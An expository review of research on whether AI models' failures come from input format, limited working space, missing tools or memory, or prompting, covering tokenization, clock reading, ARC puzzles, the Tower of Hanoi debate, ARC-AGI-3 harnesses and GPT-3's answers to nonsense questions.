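Computers store text as bytes, usually one for an English letter and three for a Chinese character. A byte-level model receives these bytes directly, not grouped into larger chunks. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-27B to work this way. They cut its list of tokens from 248,320 entries to 384, which cover the 256 possible bytes and some special markers. They kept the rest of the network and trained it further for about a week on eight graphics processors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the conversion, without written reasoning except where noted.

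| Task | Original model (tokens) | Converted model (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Spell an English word | 100 | 100 |
| Insert letters into an English word | 21.2 | 44.2 |
| Replace letters in an English word | 37.2 | 71.2 |
| All 14 tasks of CUTE, an English test of this kind | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| The same 14 tasks with written reasoning | 89.4 | 91.2 |
| Count, locate or reverse Chinese characters (four tasks) | 6 to 23 | 25 to 37 |
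| Choose the Chinese character that sounds the same | 96.5 | 57.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 92.8 | 93.6 |

The first two rows show that the original model could already spell every word it was asked to spell, so its training had taught it the letters. But it had trouble using them for something else in a single step. Written reasoning removed most of that trouble, and therefore most of the advantage of byte input.

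Counting stayed poor in both versions, so tokenization is only part of the reason models miscount letters. Answering every strawberry example with "that's just the tokenizer" overstates the tokenizer's role.

Some of the improvement in Chinese may come from the data rather than the conversion, because the extra training included a dictionary of more than 12,000 Chinese characters and the original model did not get the same training. After the conversion, the new model also lost much of what the original had learned about how characters sound, and it produces Chinese text at about a quarter of the speed.

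Other work supports this conclusion. *Bolmo* (2025) had already converted smaller models to bytes, and they did very well on character tasks while staying competitive on others. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares two models of 350 million parameters trained on the same data. The byte model was better at manipulating characters, while the token model did better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests. Ordinary models do unusually well at manipulating characters in the Amharic script. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) suggests that this is because their tokenizers have no larger chunks for the script, so the models already read it byte by byte. The same paper reports that byte models, though better than token models at such tasks, are still far from perfect.

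Tokenizers are still used mainly because they save computation. *Byte Language Models* (2026) found that models using bytes predict better than models using tokens when both have the same number of parameters, but worse when both are trained with the same amount of computation. Tokens hide individual letters from the model, but that is a fairly sensible trade-off for a company if few of its customers need to count letters.

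### How a picture arrives

In a common design, software shrinks a picture to a standard size and cuts it into small squares called patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. A neural network called an image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the language model receives these lists as a sequence, much as it receives tokens. Shrinking the picture removes fine detail, and the encoder then keeps mainly what its training rewarded. Many encoders are trained to match pictures with captions. The caption "a clock on a kitchen wall" is correct whatever time the clock shows, so matching it to the picture doesn't require the encoder to record the position of the hands.

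*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) made such failures famous with questions like whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. Clock reading has since become the standard example. Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces, in September 2025, and Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) followed its results over a year. At the launch, five people read 89.1 percent of the clocks correctly and the best of eleven models read 13.3 percent. The typical error was three minutes for people and an hour for that model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 50.1 percent for the best model and contrasts this with another model's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By September 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for people.

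The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* left open at the launch whether existing methods would be enough or clocks would need a new approach. Models of the same general kind have now closed about two-thirds of the gap. Illingworth's explanation is that a clock has a right answer and anyone can produce as many labelled clocks as they like, so developers could train for the task once somebody measured performance.

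Some of the errors probably had little to do with the encoder. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that many models answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave that answer for 73 percent of real-world clock images and GPT-5 for more than 20 percent, although hardly any of the clocks showed that time. Watches in advertisements usually show 10:10, and the models seem to have given the most common answer in their training data when they could not tell the time from the picture.

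Models showed similar habits in a test with furniture. The research group Epoch AI deliberately misassembled three pieces of IKEA furniture, then gave models the manual and a zoom tool and asked them to find the mistakes in 60 photographs. ITHome's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a score of 80 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, compared with 28 percent for the best model of November 2025. Google's and Alibaba's models almost always reported a mistake, while older models from OpenAI and Anthropic often reported none. A model with either bias would get many photographs wrong even if its encoder lost no information.

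Models have made less progress on questions whose answers must be inferred from what a picture shows. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1 percent correctly and GPT-6 Astra 53.6 percent. The researchers excluded questions that a close-up would answer, because they wanted to test intuition rather than eyesight. Even so, of the 8,573 failed answers from 25 models that they sorted by cause, 53 percent were errors of perception, such as a missed detail or a misjudged size. Another 41 percent were wrong inferences about something out of sight, and only 5 percent were faulty logic. The perception category includes errors in judging scale and direction, which some people would count as spatial reasoning.

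Inspecting a picture for longer does not reliably help. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a test of scientific images in which models could zoom in and run code. The best score was 64 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60 percent compared with 59 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Do grid puzzles test reasoning?

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find many of these puzzles easy. For years models did badly on them, and many people took the low scores as a sign that the models could not reason about anything new.

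Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that the models mostly failed to make out the grids. They point out that people also struggle when the same puzzle is presented as rows of digits. GPT-4o certainly had trouble making out grids, and a solver that cannot copy a grid is unlikely to find the rule. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) reports that when shown pictures of small ARC grids, GPT-4o got the size right about half the time and copied none of them into digits correctly.

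Wang and colleagues split the work into stages to separate the two abilities. A model first described each picture in words, one at a time, so that the description could not reveal a rule that only shows up when pictures are compared. The model then attempted the puzzle with the descriptions added. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose from 8 percent to 20 percent. On ACRE, a test about which objects switch on a light, a weak model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 22 percent alone and 34.5 percent with its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions it scored 82.5 percent, not far below GPT-4o's own 93 percent.

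The ACRE result is strong evidence, because the weak model still had to do all the reasoning. The Mini-ARC result is less clear, because GPT-4o still failed four puzzles in five with the descriptions. Wang and colleagues also attribute each failure to the first step that went wrong, so a puzzle that the model misread and could not have solved anyway counts as a perception error. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, apparently because the model could not solve some of the puzzles even when it read them correctly.

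No single format always suits a model better. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that showing ARC grids as pictures instead of text lowered scores, since text states the colour of every square exactly. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, found that pictures worked better on ARC-AGI-3, a later version made of small video games without instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept running into walls when it was given the opening level of one game as 4,096 numbers, and it used up 200 to 300 moves without finishing. It finished in 12 to 24 moves when given a picture of the same board, and in 6 when it also had a description of the layout and permission to write code. People need about 10. Banwait ran each condition only once, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference between failing and finishing is large.

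GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Poor perception, poor reasoning or both held earlier models back on these games, but these weaknesses were not limits of the approach.

### Changing only the format

Researchers can check whether the input format caused a simple failure by presenting the same content in a different format. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) does this for letters by putting separators between them, so that each becomes its own token. The letters and their order stay the same, so any change in accuracy has to come from how the text was split into tokens.

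The new format must not do part of the task for the model. Banwait also gave Gemini a harder level of the same game. Gemini failed it from screenshots alone, then cleared it in 6 moves with a written briefing. The briefing explained what the objects were and how the game worked. Working that out is most of the task in ARC-AGI-3, so this second result is much weaker evidence about perception than the first.

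A model that still fails after the change may be failing partly because of the format. Someone could describe the coffee mugs from *Humanity's First Exam* in words, saying whether each one stands in front and whether it is steaming, and then ask how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. If a model that failed on the picture now correctly answers four, it had trouble getting those facts from the picture. If it still gets the number wrong, it has trouble with counting as well, and a better image encoder would not be enough.

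## Written steps, tools and memory

Even when a question is in a suitable format, a model may have too little space to work out the answer. Most people can multiply 347 by 286 on paper, but few can give the answer immediately. A language model that has to begin its reply with the answer faces much the same difficulty. It may also lack a calculator, or any record of what it did a minute earlier. Experimenters can provide working space, tools and records without changing the model, and this sometimes has a very large effect on its score.

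### One pass through the network

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer does one round of calculation on the results of the layer below, and the model uses the top layer's results to choose the next token. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of calculation before each token, whether the user asks for the capital of France or the answer to a long sum.

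The answer to 347 × 286 is 99,242. Suppose the tokenizer splits this into 992 and 42. To write 992, the model must already have done most of the multiplication. Rounding doesn't help, since 350 × 290 is 101,500, which starts with a different digit and is one digit longer. The model has to multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, line up the nine products by column, and add them with all the carries. It has to do this in a single pass through its layers, and it can't go back to change the 992.

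Now suppose the model may write out its working:

- 347 × 6 = 2,082
- 347 × 80 = 27,760
- 347 × 200 = 69,400
- 2,082 + 27,760 = 29,842
- 29,842 + 69,400 = 99,242

Each line is a small calculation. Once the model has written 2,082, it can read the number again when it does the additions. Every token also brings a new pass through all the layers, so if the working takes 50 tokens, an 80-layer model can do up to 4,000 rounds of calculation in sequence instead of 80. If a model gets the answer wrong when it responds immediately but right with written working, it could multiply but lacked the room to do all the steps before answering.

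### What written steps add in theory

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved a general limit on what transformers can solve when they answer at once. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that output 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many operations have to happen one after another (*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, 2026). The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input gets. These circuits may use gates that take a vote among their inputs, and the number of gates may grow only as a power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such circuits can imitate any transformer that answers at once, so these transformers can't solve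 anything outside TC⁰. Their intuition is that transformers gain speed by processing all their input in parallel, but give up long sequential calculations.

The proof assumes that the number of layers stays the same as the input grows, and that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The precision assumption matters little, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical. But conclusions about what transformers cannot do are usually conditional. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that transformers cannot compute everything an ordinary computer can compute efficiently, if some of those problems need more than a tiny amount of memory, as most computer scientists believe.

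The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't give a length at which a particular model will fail. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't rule out a transformer doing it in one pass. A model that gets 347 × 286 wrong has too few layers for the method it learned, or never learned to use them well. The shell game is a better example of the theoretical limit. Tracking five cups through any number of swaps is simple, but each swap depends on the result of the last, and computer scientists generally believe the problem is outside TC⁰.

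Written steps remove the limit. Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, if it can write T steps first. In their experiments on repeated squaring and composing permutations (the cup problem in mathematical form), accuracy was much higher when models could write steps, especially for models with few layers.

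The number of steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a transformer can compute, while a number proportional to the length itself adds considerably more. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means about ten steps versus a thousand. A sentence or two of reasoning may therefore help little with a long task.

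All these proofs concern what a transformer could do with the right parameters. Only experiments can settle whether training finds those parameters.

### From worked examples to reasoning models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples before each question, with the intermediate steps written out, which they called a chain of thought. Large models imitated the examples and solved many more arithmetic problems. Later that year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's InstructGPT on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several calculations, from 17.7 percent to 78.7 percent.

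The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so its failures on the plain questions came from how it was prompted. Anyone who had asked only those questions would have seen it fail more than four times out of five, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it was unable to reason about quantities.

Reasoning models write long stretches of working without being asked, often checking their work and starting over. Models that answered without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026 on Chollet's original grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, now lists a score of 98.5 percent for the best reasoning models.

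### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known recent evidence for the toy objection is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), in which researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models break down completely once a puzzle is long enough. Gary Marcus wrote about it in the Guardian under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do".

The researchers wanted problems whose length they could increase without changing the rules, and chose four:

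- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. There are three pegs, and N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves.
- **Checker jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row, with one gap between the colours, have to change sides by sliding or jumping forwards. With N checkers of each colour, this takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
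- **River crossing.** N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks world.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, the ordinary model it was built from. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer and made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. A simulator checked every move.

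On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around seven or eight disks.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign of a limit to how far written reasoning can scale.

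Two further results seemed even more damaging. When the researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy hardly changed. Claude could also make about a hundred correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The number of moves alone can't explain that difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, training data explains part of the difference.

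They also checked how much written reasoning helped on ordinary mathematics tests. On MATH-500, ordinary models given the same number of tokens for repeated attempts did about as well as the reasoning models, with one correct attempt counting as success. The reasoning models were ahead on AIME24, a harder set of competition problems, and further ahead on AIME25. The widening gap could mean that reasoning helps more on harder problems. But people found AIME25 easier than AIME24, so the ordinary models may have done better on the older sets because they had seen some of the problems in training.

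### Impossible boats and very long answers

The objections came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the river crossings have no solution. With a boat for three people, no sequence of trips can get six or more pairs across, but the simulator counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure. (Lawsen wrote the reply with Claude Opus and credits it with most of the writing.)

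Lawsen's next point was about the length of the solutions, since each move takes about ten tokens to write and the number of moves doubles with each added disk. The last column of the table below, added here as an illustration, gives the chance of a perfect solution for an imaginary solver that has a 99 percent chance of getting each move right, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves (2^N − 1) | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake at 99 percent per move |
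|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the moves for 12 disks, so no model could have listed them for 15, however well it understood the puzzle. Some models stopped partway through and wrote that the pattern continued and that they would keep the answer short.

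Lawsen therefore asked for something shorter, a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is unsurprising because this program is a standard exercise for beginners.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the towers with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs, and defended the rest. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. Lawsen had already conceded that the collapse came well before the models ran out of tokens, and suggested that they were stopping early. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move around the fortieth.

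The revised paper also tested whether chance explained the failures. Models normally pick each token partly at random from the most likely candidates, so one unlucky pick could ruin a long answer. When the researchers made R1 always take the most likely token, it still failed at eight disks. With the usual random choice it did slightly better, solving 18.2 percent of attempts at that size.

### What later experiments found

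In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only river crossings that have a solution. Gemini solved some with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take around 200 moves. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, including the three-pair crossing that Claude 3.7 had failed and that Shojaee and colleagues had kept as evidence. It still had difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

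The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the last one had reached. The output limit therefore no longer mattered, but Gemini still failed at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to fail at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

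The researchers concluded that part of the failure is a real weakness in reasoning. Accumulated slips could explain much of it, though. The imaginary solver in the table always understands the puzzle, yet its success rate falls from 73 percent at five disks to almost nothing at ten. Dividing the list into short stages doesn't help, because the total number of moves, and so the number of chances to slip, stays the same.

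*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation more directly. The models had to give the first moves for a ten-disk tower whose disks had shuffled labels, to make a memorised solution useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a build-up of small random errors. The same kind of curve fitted results on a different problem, picking non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum, even when the prompt gave detailed instructions. R1's failure without random choice of tokens is compatible with this, because always taking the most likely token doesn't correct small errors in the calculation that ranks the tokens.

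Gemini used more tokens per request as the towers grew, until it began to fail. Each stage therefore seems to have become harder, so a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures either.

If slips are the main problem, catching them should help. Suppose three copies of the imaginary solver vote on every move, and their mistakes are independent. At least two are wrong on only about 0.03 percent of moves, and the chance of a perfect eight-disk solution rises from 8 percent to 93 percent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a similar system that gives language models one small step at a time and has them vote. It completed a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The paper also reports that a leading model working alone usually succeeds only up to five or six disks.

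Running code helps with even less effort. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on circuit problems, in which each step depends on earlier ones. On the deepest circuits, the models got 1 percent right without tools. When they could write and run code, they got 44 out of 50 right, even with unfinished answers counted as wrong.

Apple's paper was right that reasoning models lose accuracy on long sequences of exact steps, and *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to nine families of puzzles. There is much weaker evidence that the models can't reason about such puzzles at all. The largest Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing puzzles didn't test that claim, and newer models or better equipment have overcome several of the remaining failures. The breakdown at eight disks in the Tower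 of Hanoi looks mostly like a limit of the system.

### The same model with a better memory

Besides code and voting, a harness can give a model a memory of what it has tried. ARC Prize has run several models with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small video games without instructions, and the results show how much this memory can matter.

The score for each level of ARC-AGI-3 is the ratio of the actions a person needed to the actions the model needed, squared and capped at 100 percent. The person is the second-best of ten first-time players. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out, a model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1 percent for that level. A low score can therefore mean that the model was slow rather than stuck. When the test came out in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games and every leading model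 scored below 1 percent.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score surprised the company, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The official harness turned out to be discarding the model's reasoning after every action, so the model was playing games with unknown rules without any record of why it had made its earlier moves.

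OpenAI turned on two settings that any customer can use. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the score rose to 38.3 percent. News reports compared this with the 7.8 percent, but the two figures come from different sets of games. OpenAI used the public games, on which the model had scored 13.3 percent with the official harness, so the real improvement was about threefold.

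Chollet, the test's inventor, accepted such settings as fair as long as nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported results for both kinds of harness. The standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table adds newer figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

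| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 percent. The adapter was also cheaper, because a model that remembers the game doesn't have to work it out again. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra's run cost $40,705 with the standard harness and $18,817 with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". On these games, a good record of earlier play seems to help more than long reasoning before each move.

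The model still matters a great deal. The best score on ARC Prize's common set-up rose from under 1 percent to 81.2 percent in about nine months. Many current models, such as Grok 4.7 at 10 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at about 6 percent, remain near the bottom of the official list.

Practice on similar games may account for some of the rise. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, scored 30.2 percent in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

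A harness can also let a model make repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of ten succeeds 89 percent of the time. This is useful only when something can identify the successful attempt, as Lean does for a proof. Ten different answers to an ordinary question don't help a user much if the user can't check them.

### If a tool does the work

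Shojaee and colleagues didn't let the models use tools, and they defend the decision in their revised paper by comparing it to a mathematics exam. A student complains about having to integrate by hand when software can do it instantly, but the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands. They also mention the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language.

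This is a good argument for the Tower of Hanoi, because programs that solve it are all over the web and a model that prints one may be repeating what it saw in training. Lawsen's experiment shows that the models could produce the method, which refutes the idea that they had none, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have invented it.

The researchers also argue, less convincingly, that a model that can't carry out a sequence of steps reliably can't be expected to write complex code. But writing a program is a different job from executing it by hand. The Tower of Hanoi program is a few lines long, while the solution for ten disks has 1,023 moves, and plenty of competent programmers would make a mistake working through them.

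Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become interesting when no known program exists and the solver has to develop one. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this case. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 percent to 95.4 percent, though Schema reran weak games at a higher setting and kept the better score, which inflates the result somewhat. The computer runs the program, but the model has to discover the rules, which is the difficult part and which no code interpreter can do alone.

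The adapters contribute even less. They keep the model's earlier reasoning available but contain no strategy for any game, so crediting them with solving the games would be as strange as crediting a notebook with solving the problems written in it.

Some harnesses do account for much of a system's performance. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and zero on an unfamiliar game. Much of the skill behind the first score evidently came from the people who built the harness. Testing a system on a task its builders have never seen is a good way to find out whether a score reflects the system's ability or theirs.

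The sceptic's question therefore has different answers for a model and for the system people use. Writing out 1,023 moves without a mistake tests GPT-6 Astra itself, which matters because some work, such as following a long legal argument, can't easily be handed to a program. Someone who wants a ten-disk tower solved can use an AI product that runs code, so a failure without tools is poor evidence against that product. Likewise, a score of 99.9 percent with an adapter is poor evidence of what the model does without one. Step 5 of the toy objection, the forecast, is about what people can build with the approach, so success with a general-purpose tool counts there.

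Tools can also hide a weakness from users who rely on the answer. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that letting models run code raised their accuracy on final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points but made their written reasoning shallower. The reasoning also became less coherent as the models used the tool more often. They tended to reduce a problem to what code could calculate. If a program confirms a formula for the first thousand numbers, the formula is probably right, but a user who asked for a proof still doesn't have one.

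## How the question is put and what the model was trained to do

A model can receive a question in a suitable format, with enough working space and the right tools, and still answer wrongly because of how someone asked it. The first versions of GPT-3 show this most clearly, because OpenAI had trained them only to continue text, and the best continuation is not always a correct answer. If a character in a novel gets every date wrong, the best prediction of that character's next line contains a wrong date. A model that supplies one has done what it was trained to do, even if it would give the right date in another context.

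### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker tested how close GPT-3 came to passing for a person in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He began every session with OpenAI's suggested opening text for questions and answers. This text had five sensible questions, such as who won the World Series in 1995, each followed by a direct and correct answer. Lacker then added his own question and let the model continue.

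GPT-3 did well on most ordinary questions, though it answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker then asked it nonsense questions. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it answered Queen Elizabeth I.

That last answer is wrong but hardly random. For 1620 the model gave James I and for 1700 William Penn, and Lacker noticed that everyone it named had been in charge of something connected with the later United States. He called the answers good guesses, in a sense. GPT-3 had the relevant history, but it never rejected a question, and nothing in the opening text suggested that it could. Lacker warned that a different opening could change the model's behaviour drastically.

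Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon demonstrated this by adding an introduction to the prompt about a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then gave that reply to questions it had answered for Lacker. Cammarata said the model is "not trying to be right" and only completes what the AI in the text would do.

Cammarata hadn't tried many prompts and thought he might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti ran a larger test, described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. Sabeti put more examples of both nonsense and sensible questions in the prompt and set the model to always output its most likely continuation. By his count, the model correctly sorted 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. These totals exclude the last two rows of the table, which come from follow-up questions he asked but did not score.

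| Kind of question | Example | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | How many Pizza Huts are there in California? | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible, about something impossible | Can I walk to Mars? | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible, but nobody could know | What's Larry Page's Gmail password? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How many kidneys does a pencil have? | 14 of 15 |
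| Sensible questions resembling the nonsense ones above | How many kidneys does a cow have? | 5 of 5 |
| Sensible rewrites of the nonsense examples in the prompt | Where do people learn to play piano? | 2 of 8 |

The cow and pencil questions are good evidence that GPT-3 did more than react to odd words, since both contain "kidneys". The piano question is evidence of a cruder method, because GPT-3 rejected the sensible version, apparently for looking like "Where do rocks learn to play piano?", which the prompt had used as an example of nonsense. GPT-3 could also sort a question correctly and still answer it wrongly, as when it accepted "Can I walk to Mars?" as sensible and answered yes.

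### Hofstadter's nine questions

Two years after Cammarata's prompt, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter treated the same kind of answer as proof that GPT-3 was hollow. He and his colleague David Bender had asked it nine absurd questions, and he published the answers in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (The Economist, June 2022). Its answers included a world record of 18 hours and 33 minutes for walking across the English Channel and the claim that fried eggs typically have toast and fruit for breakfast.

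Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought it had no concepts, only a vast amount of absorbed text. Because none of that text discussed dropping a grain of salt on the Andromeda galaxy, he argued, the model babbled without any sense that it was babbling. He allowed that networks that also see, hear and act might one day recognise absurd questions.

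Hofstadter's article doesn't give the text that came before the questions. In the LessWrong forum post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a user called rictic instructed GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to nonsense and reported that it could often tell nonsense questions from sensible ones. Slides on the National Academies website show a similar experiment by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, in which GPT-3 answered "Nonsense" to the questions about the English Channel and about moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt.

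One commenter on the LessWrong post gave a good argument for Hofstadter's side. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model should begin almost certain that a question makes sense. Suppose it gives nonsense a probability of 1 in 3 with a warning and 1 in 10,000 without one, and objects only when the probability reaches 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. With the warning, the odds start at 1 to 2, so the model needs evidence that is 8 times as likely if the question is nonsense as if it makes sense. Without the warning, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the evidence must be about 40,000 times as likely.

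Superficial clues can supply a factor of 8. For instance, "prime number" and "Obama" seldom occur in the same sentence. But a factor of 40,000 seems to require some grasp of what bridges and countries are. If so, the warning made a hard test easy, and passing the easy version doesn't refute Hofstadter.

The probabilities are guesses, but the argument is serious. Its weakness is that it assumes GPT-3 would have produced an objection whenever it classified a question as nonsense. In a transcript where every question gets a direct answer, a direct answer is still the likely continuation, even when the question is silly. One foolish answer also makes another more likely, because it becomes part of the transcript the model is continuing.

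Ernest Davis, who had found the statistical flaw in Scott Alexander's retests of GPT-3, suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not they made sense (Davis 2022). To test this more directly, he allowed "I don't know" as a third reply and asked questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 answered "Yo be real" when he asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad.

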